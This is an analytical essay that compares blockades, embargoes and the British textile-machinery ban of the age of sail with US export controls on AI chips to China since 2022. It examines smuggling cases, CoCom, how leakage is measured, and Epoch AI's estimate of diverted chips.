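# Blockade-running and AI chip smuggling: what the age of sail predicts about export control enforcement

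## Blockades, embargoes and chip export controls: what each one forbids

Since October 2022 the United States has forbidden companies to sell the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to buyers in China without a government licence, but smugglers still carry them there. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the smuggled chips had reached the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 processors by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate has a wide range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

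Governments have long tried to cut off trade with their rivals, and the wars between Britain and France from about 1750 to 1815 left a long record of how merchants evaded these bans. They slipped past warships at night, bribed customs officers, forged ships' papers and sent goods through neutral ports. The bans of that period differed a good deal, so whether this record helps predict how the chip controls will fare depends on what kind of ban they are.

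In a *blockade*, warships stop vessels entering or leaving an enemy's ports. In an *embargo*, a government bans trade by its own subjects or from its own ports. An *export control* is narrower and bars sellers from supplying named goods to named destinations or users without a government licence. A blockade is an act of war and applies to foreigners, so a neutral Danish captain whom the Royal Navy caught entering Brest could lose his ship and cargo without having broken any Danish law. An embargo applies to a country's own people, who can be tried in its courts for breaking it. American export controls also apply first to American sellers, but the US government claims authority over foreign companies that handle the goods later.

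### AI chips, AI servers and their makers

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a chip as a device generally smaller than a postage stamp, with billions of components that store, move and process data. An AI chip is a large, expensive chip that performs many simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The design grew out of graphics processors for video games, and engineers still call the chips graphics processing units, or GPUs. An AI server is a computer that contains several of these chips, often eight, with memory, cooling and fast links between the chips. A data centre joins thousands of servers into one machine. Smugglers deal in both loose chips and whole servers.

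The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips at issue. Its A100, H100 and H200 come from older generations and its B200 from a newer one. AMD, another American company, sells competing chips. Neither company runs its own chip factories. TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures the H200 for Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Three suppliers make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts their 2023 market shares at 53 percent for SK Hynix and 38 percent for Samsung, both Korean, and 9 percent for the American company Micron. Server makers such as Supermicro and Dell then buy the chips and build them into machines, and from that point the number of parties a chip can pass through grows quickly.

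American officials give military reasons for the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. When it published its first rule on AI chips, it said it feared they would be used for weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses (BIS, 2022). A year later, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (BIS, 2023) said AI could help an army make faster and more accurate decisions, improve its planning and logistics, and be used for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited facial recognition for surveillance.

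There is also a broader economic and strategic reason for the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes semiconductors as "fundamental to most industrial and national security activities", and policymakers in the United States and China expect much of their countries' future competitiveness to depend on AI. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the country should hold "as large a lead as possible" in such technologies. Because a lead is a matter of degree, a ban that leaks can still protect one if it makes the rival's supply smaller, later or more expensive. The fact that some chips get through therefore does not settle whether the controls work.

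### The chip rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It added advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to the list of controlled goods; required licences for goods bound for supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China; and extended American authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Other provisions covered chipmaking machines. BIS brought the rule in quickly and took comments afterwards. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defends this on the grounds that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

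The 2022 rule identified restricted chips by both their processing power and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with slower links, which were legal to sell. CSIS describes them as engineered to stay under the limit of 600 gigabytes a second. On 17 October 2023, BIS closed that gap by replacing the link speed test with one for performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that she would control any chip it redesigned around the new limit "the very next day."

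The 2023 rule also widened the map. It required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials would start from a presumption of denial, which means that they refuse an application unless the applicant can show good cause. For a further group of countries BIS required licences but presumed that it would grant them, because it had read reports that buyers were diverting chips through third countries and it wanted to see the shipments. (*Diversion* means sending goods that a seller lawfully sold to one buyer on to a forbidden one.)

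The US then tightened its controls before starting to relax them. Nvidia had designed another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, to stay within the 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that the H20 needed a licence as well, according to Nvidia (2025). In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant those licences, Fortune (2025) reported. On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for a much stronger chip, the H200, and its equivalents.

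The most recent rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It restricts the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies, and it requires licences for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It also formally cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the government never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the four years as a progressive expansion of the controls "albeit in fits and starts", which seems fair. Throughout, the government of the selling country has decided which goods sellers may export.

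### The bans of the age of sail

Britain blockaded French ports repeatedly between the Seven Years' War (1756 to 1763) and the fall of Napoleon. Warships cruised off the harbours, stopped merchant vessels, including neutral ones, and sent any they seized to a prize court, which decided whether the captors could keep the ship and cargo. The number of warships available limited how much coast Britain could blockade. In May 1806 the British government declared a blockade of the whole coast from Brest to the river Elbe, but applied the ban in full only between the Seine and Ostend. The Orders in Council of 1807, decrees that ministers issued in the king's name, went further and forbade neutral ships to trade with France and its allies unless they first called at a British port.

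Napoleon answered with the Continental System. His Berlin Decree of 21 November 1806 forbade all trade with Britain and ordered the seizure of British goods throughout France and its dependent and allied states. The Milan Decree of December 1807 extended seizure to neutral ships that had used a British port or paid a British duty. The system lasted, with many interruptions, until Napoleon's first abdication in April 1814. In the terms set out above, it was an import ban enforced on land, although the Berlin Decree declared the British Isles to be "in a state of blockade" and many books still call it the Continental Blockade. Napoleon had lost much of his battle fleet at Trafalgar in 1805 and had no squadrons to station off Liverpool or London, but he had customs officers and soldiers along most of the coast of Europe.

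The United States, caught between Britain and France, tried withholding its own trade. Under the Embargo Act, which President Thomas Jefferson signed in December 1807, American ships could not sail for foreign ports, and further acts in 1808 closed the land route into Canada. The policy aimed to make both countries respect American shipping by denying them American goods and buyers. It hurt American merchants more than anyone in London or Paris, and Congress ended it in March 1809.

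Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery resembles chip export controls more closely than the wartime restrictions do. From 1750 Parliament forbade the export of tools for making woollen and silk cloth. It added tools for cotton and linen in 1774, and machines, models and plans in 1781. A separate law barred skilled workmen from emigrating to practise their trades abroad. Parliament repealed that law in 1824, but the ban on machines lasted until 1843. Britain was the leading manufacturer of cloth, and Parliament wanted to keep the machinery and skills in the country.

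The Union blockade of the Confederacy, from 1861 to 1865, falls outside the age of sail, since steamships made most of the successful runs. It is still useful because historians have counted the voyages far better than those of the Napoleonic period.

### Who forbids the trade, and where officers can stop it

Under blockades, embargoes and chip export controls alike, smugglers defy a government and profit from scarcity. The three differ in who imposes the ban, where on the journey officers can seize the goods, and whether the government at the destination helps enforce the ban or works against it.

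| Regime | Who forbids the trade | Where officers can stop the goods | The government at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Navy's blockades of France | The buyer's enemy | At sea, off the enemy's ports | Works against the blockade |
| Continental System, 1806–1814 | The buyer's own ruler or his overlord | At the landing place and inland | Imposes the ban, though local rulers often connive at smuggling |
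| US Embargo Act, 1807–1809 | The seller's government | At the source: American ports and the Canadian border | Welcomes the goods |
| British ban on exporting textile machinery, to 1843 | The seller's government | At the source: British ports | Often welcomes the machines and recruits the men who can build them |
| Union blockade, 1861–1865 | The buyer's enemy | At sea, off Southern ports | Works against the blockade and runs ships of its own |
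| US chip controls, since 2022 | The seller's government | At the source, and in third countries whose governments cooperate | Allows the resale of smuggled chips; limits some licensed imports |

The chip controls belong with the Embargo Act and the machinery ban. American officials can refuse a licence, inspect an export declaration, question a company about its customers and prosecute people who lie to them, all at or near the point of sale. The navy does not stop freighters bound for Shanghai to look for GPUs. A chip smuggler therefore needs a plausible buyer and convincing documents rather than the fast ship and dark night needed to evade a naval squadron. Evidence about customs officers in Boston or Liverpool is more relevant here than evidence about the odds of slipping past a squadron, which has rather little bearing on chip smuggling.

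Of those two supplier's bans, the machinery ban is closer in purpose to the chip controls. Jefferson stopped almost all exports to almost everyone, hoping the loss of trade would change British and French policy. Parliament picked out particular goods in which Britain led, because a rival could use them to catch up, and BIS does much the same. The resemblance is strongest in the less-noticed controls on what a country needs to make its own chips. CSIS describes the American strategy as a sequence that blocks first the chips, then the software and machines needed to make them, and then the components needed to build those machines. Parliament extended its ban by a similar logic, from tools to machines to models and plans.

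The Embargo Act is the better guide to what such a ban costs the country that imposes it. A supplier's ban takes sales from the country's own merchants, who can lobby against it, whereas a blockade hurts the enemy's merchants. New England shipowners helped to end the embargo after about fifteen months. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge on unsold H20 chips and related purchase commitments in the same quarter that the government imposed the licence requirement, and the government reversed course in about three months.

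American law also reaches further than either of the old supplier's bans did. Jefferson's collectors had authority over American ports and ships and the roads to Canada, but not over a cargo that had reached Halifax. BIS claims authority over a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if it never enters the United States, because the factory uses American technology. Its rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country. This claim has some force because the industry is concentrated. Nearly every restricted American chip in 2026 starts with a handful of designers and a few factories, all of which want to stay on good terms with the US government, whereas in 1808 almost any farmer near the border had something to smuggle.

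Export controls are harder to enforce after the first lawful sale. A server that a company in Southeast Asia buys in its own name is still subject to American rules, but American officers cannot enter the warehouse to count the machines unless the local government or the owner agrees. The largest prosecution so far concerns this stage. According to Epoch AI, the US Department of Justice accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a pass-through company that sent servers on to China. If the charge is true, the goods left the factory in an apparently ordinary sale.

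Napoleon's Continental System applied at the destination, barring British goods from the Continent. The powerful navy was on the smugglers' side, unlike in the usual picture of blockade-running, where weak traders slip past one. Britain was the leading naval power and the leading manufacturer, and its government wanted British goods to reach the Continent. The Royal Navy escorted merchant convoys into the Baltic and seized Heligoland, an island off the German coast that merchants then used as a depot. Napoleon ruled the land but had almost no power at sea. His failure does not show that a great power cannot starve a rival of technology, because he was trying to keep out the leading producer's goods while that producer's government worked to get them in, whereas chip smugglers have the producer's government against them.

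Napoleon had an advantage that Washington lacks, because he controlled the shore where smuggled goods landed, or at least pressured the men who did. His officers could search a warehouse in Frankfurt weeks after the coffee or cotton had come ashore, and in 1810 he ordered them to burn the British manufactured goods they found. Smuggled goods therefore remained at risk until they reached the customer. In China the risk from American law largely ends at the border, because, as Epoch AI points out, selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there. Dealers can advertise, and Epoch AI cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. The chip controls are thus probably stronger than the Continental System where the goods are made but plainly weaker where they arrive, so American officials have to stop the chips near the start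 of the journey or along the way.

The Chinese government, however, wants Chinese companies to depend less on American chips, and it has restricted imports of the same H200s that Washington agreed to license. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that Beijing was approving deliveries one by one and that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, according to AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and Nvidia had stopped shipping more.

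Beijing's ban does resemble the Continental System, since Napoleon also wanted to shut out a leading foreign producer's goods partly so that industry at home could grow in their place. The ban doesn't help Washington enforce its own controls, because an official in Shenzhen who turns back a licensed H200 is carrying out Chinese industrial policy and has no duty to look for a smuggled B200. It can even change which government a smuggler is evading. Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong already counts as China under American export controls, so a trader who smuggled some of those stored H200s from there to the mainland would mainly be evading Beijing's ban.

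## The argument from blockade-running to chips, premise by premise

Writers on sanctions often reach for the age of sail. The National's *Lessons from Napoleon on how economic warfare can seriously backfire* (2025), an opinion piece, goes from the collapse of the Continental System to a warning for any leader who tries to isolate a rival today. Such pieces rarely spell out the steps in between. For AI chips, they would run roughly as follows:

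1. In the age of sail, bans on goods in strong demand leaked persistently.
2. They leaked because the goods sold for more on the forbidden side, third parties profited from the trade, surveillance was expensive, and the people enforcing the bans had divided interests.
3. The same four causes act on AI chips.
4. Nothing peculiar to chips cancels those causes.

Therefore chips will leak, and by similar routes.

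Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is only likely, because it rests on a pattern in past cases.

### The old leaks and their causes

Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, the old case most like a chip control, leaked badly. Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma* calls it "always porous, never absolute". English mills first used the water frame, a spinning machine driven by a water wheel, in 1769. France had such frames by 1779 and the Netherlands by 1785. Parliament did not extend its ban from tools to machines until 1781, so the French date is limited evidence that the ban leaked. At least 1,000 British artisans also went to France between 1710 and 1800, and Samuel Slater took the water frame to the United States despite the law against skilled workers emigrating.

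According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a short blog post about the historian David Jeremy's research on how exporters got round the ban, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. Insurers can sell this insurance at a bearable price only if most cargoes get through. British officials were also bad at identifying lawbreakers abroad. The exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them. The government eventually abandoned most of the restrictions as unenforceable.

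Peter Andreas, a political scientist at Brown University, follows the pattern from colonial times to the present in *Smuggler Nation: How Illicit Trade Made America* (2013). The Council on Foreign Relations' review of the book quotes his thesis that "states make smuggling and smuggling makes the state". A government creates smuggling when it outlaws or taxes a trade, then builds up customs services and patrols to fight it. Tougher enforcement raises the profits of whoever still gets through, which attracts new people and new methods. Officials have often been on the smugglers' side. After independence, for example, American officials encouraged their citizens to evade the British machinery ban, and Andreas suggests that China is now doing the same to the United States.

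A second Council on Foreign Relations review describes how the aim of American enforcement changed. Early smugglers mostly evaded tariffs, and customs officers only had to limit smuggling. Later governments banned some goods outright and tried to stop the trade in them, which took far more policing. The chip controls are closer to these bans, so a record made up largely of tariff evasion may understate how much effort it takes to enforce them.

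### The same causes in the chip trade

Chinese demand for American chips has been strong. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two of which were trained on Chinese chips.

The price gap is harder to show. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. This counts against the argument, although smuggling itself may have narrowed the gap, since dealers who can all get stock will undercut one another. Still, according to CNAS's summary of the paper (2025), smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcing export controls.

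Third parties do profit. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company that American investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. When it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, it had no customers and very little money, but it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Danish and American shipowners similarly made money in 1806 from a war they were not part of.

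Surveillance is thin as well as expensive, as it was for the consul in Philadelphia. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. As of May 2024, it reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its own staff. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China, and its enforcement budget had fallen in real terms while its duties grew.

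The enforcers' interests are divided too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd statement for a bureau to make about its own regulation. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), an article based on CNN's reporting, says that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. Sellers have mixed motives as well. Exporters commit a crime only if they break the rules wilfully, so Grunewald and Fist argue that companies have reason to check their customers no more than they must.

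On Napoleon's coasts, divided interests often took the form of bribery, and an officer who took money to look away gained from every cargo. The division over chips is a cabinet dispute rather than bribery, and a president can settle it quickly. Divided interests may therefore be a less durable cause of leakage for chips than they were for coffee and cotton.

The claim that nothing peculiar to chips cancels the old causes is the weakest of the four. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, quotes an expert named Sanders, who thinks the United States could cut chip smuggling "to negligible levels" if it had the political will, using technology that verifies a chip's location. Parliament had no such way to locate a spinning frame. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution* also points out that American penalties frighten many foreign companies into compliance, while British officials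 in the 1780s could do little to a buyer abroad. If Sanders is right, the claim could hold in 2026 but stop being true within a few years.

### When a leak counts as a failure

Critics of the controls often go further and say that because chips leak, the controls have failed. This requires the extra premise that the controls achieve their purpose only if almost nothing gets through. Whether that is true depends on the purpose, and American officials have given more than one.

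The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its November 2026 rule will "undermine" the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced AI models. It also wants to keep computing power away from military and intelligence work. Training a leading model takes a great many chips, so every thousand that BIS keeps out hinders training somewhat. A weapons laboratory may need far fewer, so a leak too small to help an AI company much could still defeat the military purpose. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite a *New York Times* investigation that found more than a dozen state-affiliated Chinese organisations had bought restricted chips, including some under sanctions for modernising the Chinese military.

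Supporters of the controls tend to apply a looser standard. One expert in The Cipher Brief says the goal should be to make evasion "costly, risky, and limited in scale", and Sanders argues that the controls are still effective at the current level of smuggling. This standard is sensible but also convenient, because supporters never have to admit failure unless they say how much smuggling counts as limited.

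Export controls can also fail even if no chips are smuggled. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the American aim as slowing Chinese AI and gaining time, and argues that export controls alone will largely fail to do this, for reasons beyond smuggling. Judging the controls therefore requires measuring both how many chips got through and how much the remaining shortage held the buyers back.

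### Few cases, and the temptation to pick the ones that fit

The period had only a handful of large bans, and they were not independent. The Berlin Decree led to the Orders in Council and then to the Embargo Act within about thirteen months, and many of the same merchants and ships faced all three. The three bans' failures are therefore weaker evidence than three independent failures would be.

Most of the bans were also wartime measures. War gave the enforcers warships and soldiers, and The National notes that Napoleon had to divert troops from the battlefield to police his ban. BIS has no comparable force. But war also reduced the ordinary trade that could hide smuggled goods, whereas the United States and China still trade on a huge scale. These differences have opposite effects, and it is hard to say which matters more. They affect the machinery ban least, because it ran through both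 war and peace.

The historical records are also skewed, because court files cover the smugglers whom officers caught and memoirs cover those who liked to boast. A merchant who smuggled quietly for ten years and retired may have left nothing. The evidence on chips has similar gaps. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, but they call the sellers' stock figures "patchy and likely unreliable". Researchers have better evidence on smuggling to Russia because they could examine Russian weapons that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Nobody is in a position to do the same in China. In December 2026, senators pressed Jensen Huang, who had led Nvidia through these years, for the number of diverted chips, and McGuire reports that they did not get it.

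The worst mistake would be to choose cases by how they ended. The National generalizes from one ban that collapsed to economic coercion as a whole. Someone who wanted the opposite lesson could cite the British blockade of the United States in the War of 1812, when American exports fell from about $61 million in 1811 to about $7 million in 1814. *Smuggler Nation* is little help here because a history of smuggling naturally focuses on bans that people evaded. A fair comparison has to include the bans that mostly held and examine what made them different.

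### Nearer precedents: China's own record and CoCom

Grunewald and Fist don't use the age of sail. The "historical precedent" in their paper is China's own record of smuggling American technology, which has rarely led to penalties. They cite customs data showing that China shipped more than $570 million worth of American chips to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. The precedent is fairly persuasive because it is recent and involves the right country and the right kind of goods. But those chips were leaving China, so the figures show that traders there know how to get round American rules but are weaker evidence of how easily chips get in. And because penalties were rare, the record can't show what would happen if they became common.

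The strongest alternative to the age of sail as a precedent for chip controls is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to withhold advanced technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Members met in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, including computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. The Dartmouth political scientists Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom.

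The list of controlled goods grows. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on keeping controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. A longer list means more licence applications to judge and gives allies more reason to defect.

The Soviet Union obtained key technologies despite export controls, but still fell behind. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The Defense Department calculated that the Soviet effort had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. Soviet industry made poor use of what it got, because managers had to meet quotas and gained little by trying new methods. One chemical plant had its British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell the operator to use both hands and turn it three times counterclockwise. Galeev and Sastry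 write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that Soviet organisations also bid against each other, so a truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer.

The remaining lesson is that the partners quarrelled. When the United States extended its sanctions to European companies after Poland declared martial law in 1981, European governments told the companies to ignore them. Japan's Toshiba refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were selling similar ones. The machines helped make Soviet submarines quieter.

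Scholars who agree on most of these facts disagree about whether CoCom worked, and much of the disagreement is over what it was for. Lind and Mastanduno say it clearly failed if the goal was to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a military equal, but that its record is less clear if the goal was to keep a Western lead. Galeev and Sastry, after describing decades of evasion, conclude that "for all intents and purposes, it worked".

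CoCom resembles the chip controls more closely than any blockade by sailing ships does, so it is the better guide to questions about allies and lists. Its members restricted listed technologies where they were sold, and the United States depended on allies whose companies wanted the sales. Officials also lost track of equipment once it left the factory, which Galeev and Sastry regard as a frequent cause of failure. Lind and Mastanduno, however, expect cooperation to be harder this time. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was at most a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

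The older record is more useful for understanding the smugglers. Soviet acquisition was largely a state operation. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. Like the merchants of 1807, most of the chip sellers whom reporters have interviewed are private dealers out for profit. They respond to prices and risks in a way that a KGB officer following orders does not.

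It also includes a buyer that could use the technology it obtained. Lind and Mastanduno stress that Chinese companies absorb foreign technology far better than Soviet ones did, so China may not repeat the Soviet failure. The United States of 1790 is a closer match for China. It lagged Britain in technology but had a commercial economy, and the Rhode Island merchant Moses Brown was ready to finance Slater's machines.

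### What the argument predicts

A useful prediction about chip smuggling specifies how many chips will leak, when and by what route, and includes a result that would prove it wrong. "Chips will leak" is too vague, since a single smuggled chip would confirm it. Grunewald and Fist made a useful prediction in October 2023, when they gave a 50 percent chance that a concerted effort would smuggle more than 12,500 chips into China in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was around 140,000. Their forecast was much too low, which is obvious only because they gave a number and a year.

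The age-of-sail record supports the expectations below, some of them more firmly than others.

| Subject | What the old record leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | A substantial share gets through every year, and officers seize only a small part of it | Smuggling falls to a negligible level while demand stays strong |
| Price | The markup rises when enforcement tightens and shrinks as new routes open | Prices do not respond to enforcement |
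| Transit hubs | When officials close one hub, the trade moves to another within months | Imports fall in the closed hub and rise nowhere else |
| Papers | Most goods travel through ordinary ports under plausible documents | Most smugglers rely on hiding the goods |
| Licences | Governments grant exceptions that let in large quantities lawfully | The rules hold for years without major exceptions |
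| Traceability | Sellers and officials lose track of goods soon after the sale | Location checks find most diverted chips |
| Remote use | Buyers need the goods at home, so they smuggle them | Chinese companies get more computing power by renting abroad than by smuggling |
| Substitution | The country under the ban makes some of what it cannot buy, at a higher cost | Home production stays negligible after years of scarcity |

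Much of the evidence on chips was public before anyone could have used such a list to forecast it, so correctly predicting future events would be more convincing. The November 2026 rule offers an early test. Its five high-risk countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. If the old pattern holds, chip imports in 2027 will jump in countries just outside that group, without enough new data centres to explain the increase.

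## Leakage: how much gets through and how it is measured

Leakage is the quantity of restricted goods that reaches a forbidden destination against the rules, measured against a stated total. The choice of total can determine whether leakage looks large or small. Nvidia calls chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but about a third of China's. A company that sells worldwide and an official who wants to slow Chinese AI could accept the same count and still disagree about whether it is large.

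Historians of blockades have the same problem because they can measure leakage by the share of voyages that succeed, the volume of trade compared with peacetime, the share of the target's supply that smugglers bring in, or the price of goods at the destination. These measures gave very different results for the Union blockade in the American Civil War.

### The Union blockade: many successful runs, little trade

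Stephen Wise, in *Lifeline of the Confederacy* (1988), counts about 1,300 attempts by steamers to run the Union blockade, of which more than 1,000 succeeded. By this measure the blockade leaked badly, since more than three runs in four got through. But most of the nearly 300 steamers that took part were eventually lost: the Union captured 136, and another 85 sank, burned or ran aground. The average steamer made just over four runs, or two round trips. Frank Owsley, an earlier historian, estimated that the risk of capture rose from about one in ten in 1861 to one in two by 1865.

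The South exported nearly ten million bales of cotton in the three years before the Civil War, but blockade-runners carried out only about half a million in the four years of fighting. The yearly rate fell by about 96 percent.

Both figures can be right because a success rate counts only attempted runs. Before the war, large sailing ships had carried most of the cotton. Few owners would risk a slow ship against steam warships, and the low, fast steamers that took over had much less room for cargo.

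The navy caused only part of the fall. In 1861 Southern planters and merchants held cotton back, hoping that a shortage would force Britain to recognise the Confederacy. Planters then cut production from 4.5 million bales in 1861 to about 450,000 in 1863, partly because the South needed food and partly because they could not ship the crop. Some cotton also left overland, through Mexico or across the lines to Northern buyers. But cotton figures leave out some of the damage the blockade did. David Surdam argues in *Northern Naval Superiority and the Economics of the American Civil War* (2001) that it also disrupted trade between Southern ports and pushed heavy goods onto railways that could not handle them.

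A third way to measure leakage is by share of supply. Wise calculates that runners brought in at least 400,000 rifles (more than 60 percent of the Confederacy's modern arms) and about a third of the lead its army needed. Someone could therefore call the blockade a failure by citing the rifles or a success by citing the cotton.

For AI chips, the share of supply is the most useful measure, because the United States aims to limit China's computing power. The rifles are the more worrying precedent for American officials, because when cargo space is scarce, smugglers have reason to fill it with goods that are small, valuable and urgently needed.

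### Tight and loose years under Napoleon and Jefferson

Leakage under the Continental System varied widely from year to year. According to figures in Eli Heckscher's *The Continental System* (1922), British exports to northern Europe were worth roughly £10 million in 1805, before the Berlin Decree. They fell to about £2 million in 1808, recovered to nearly £8 million in 1810 and dropped to about £1.5 million in 1811. François Crouzet's *L'économie britannique et le blocus continental* (1958), the standard study of the British side, attributes the swings to how seriously Napoleon enforced the ban. The ban hurt British trade from mid-1807 to mid-1808 and again from mid-1810 to 1812. In between, wars in Spain and Austria diverted Napoleon's troops and attention, and the coast reopened to British goods.

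Despite its reputation for leaking, the ban cut the trade by about four-fifths when there were spare soldiers to enforce it. This weakens the simple prediction that smugglers always win. It also means an average over the whole period would not describe any of the years well.

Even in years of strict enforcement, the Continental System did not always hurt Britain as a whole. Total British exports hardly changed between 1807 and 1808, because merchants who had lost customers in Hamburg found others in Latin America.

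The export figures also overstate what reached customers, since British clerks recorded goods as they left Britain. In the autumn of 1810, officials in Baltic ports confiscated many cargoes that the clerks had already recorded as exports. The figures also included goods that piled up in warehouses on Heligoland and had not yet reached the Continent.

The Embargo Act seems to have stopped most of the trade it covered. Recorded American exports fell from $108 million in 1807 to $22 million in 1808. The 1808 figure includes nearly three months of lawful trade from before the embargo, because the government's accounting year ended on 30 September, but it leaves out whatever smugglers took over the Canadian border or landed in the West Indies under false pretences.

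Prices help measure leakage because they respond to all trade, recorded or not. If smugglers had moved most of the usual cargoes during the embargo, cotton and flour would have kept much of their value in American ports. Douglas Irwin, in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (2005), finds that the home price of leading exports fell by roughly a quarter while the price of imported goods rose by about a third, and he estimates that the embargo cost about 5 percent of national income. Jeffrey Frankel, in *The 1807–1809 Embargo Against Great Britain* (1982), uses prices on both sides of the Atlantic to argue that the policy did Britain more harm than historians usually think. Both findings suggest that the embargo did restrict trade in practice.

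### How Epoch AI reaches 660,000

There are no customs records of smuggled chips, so Epoch AI estimates their number in two ways, one based on chips that left lawful supply chains and the other on chips on sale in China. It converts each chip model into H100-equivalents based on how many 8-bit calculations it can do per second. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200 as about two and a half.

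The first estimate begins with Epoch AI's table of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and journalism. The table excludes attempts known to have failed. Its smallest entry is six A100s that reporters traced to a college student. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the case of the Singapore company Megaspeed (about 111,000) make up nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total.

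Epoch AI then applies discounts, because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case went to China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 missing chips did. After that, it applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80 percent.

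After applying these discounts, Epoch AI allows for undetected smuggling, using a median detection rate of 25 percent. Its median for diversion is 530,000. Dividing 282,000 by 25 percent without the discounts would give 1.13 million, more than twice as much.

Taking the middle of each range shows where most of the difference comes from:

- Three-quarters of the Supermicro total is about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
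- Half of the Megaspeed total is about 56,000.
- The smaller cases add about 30,000, which makes 192,000 in all.
- An accuracy of 80 percent reduces this to about 153,000.
- Dividing by 25 percent gives about 610,000.

The remaining gap arises because Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with new random values for the uncertain quantities. The median of the results can differ from the result of a single calculation that uses the middle value of each quantity.

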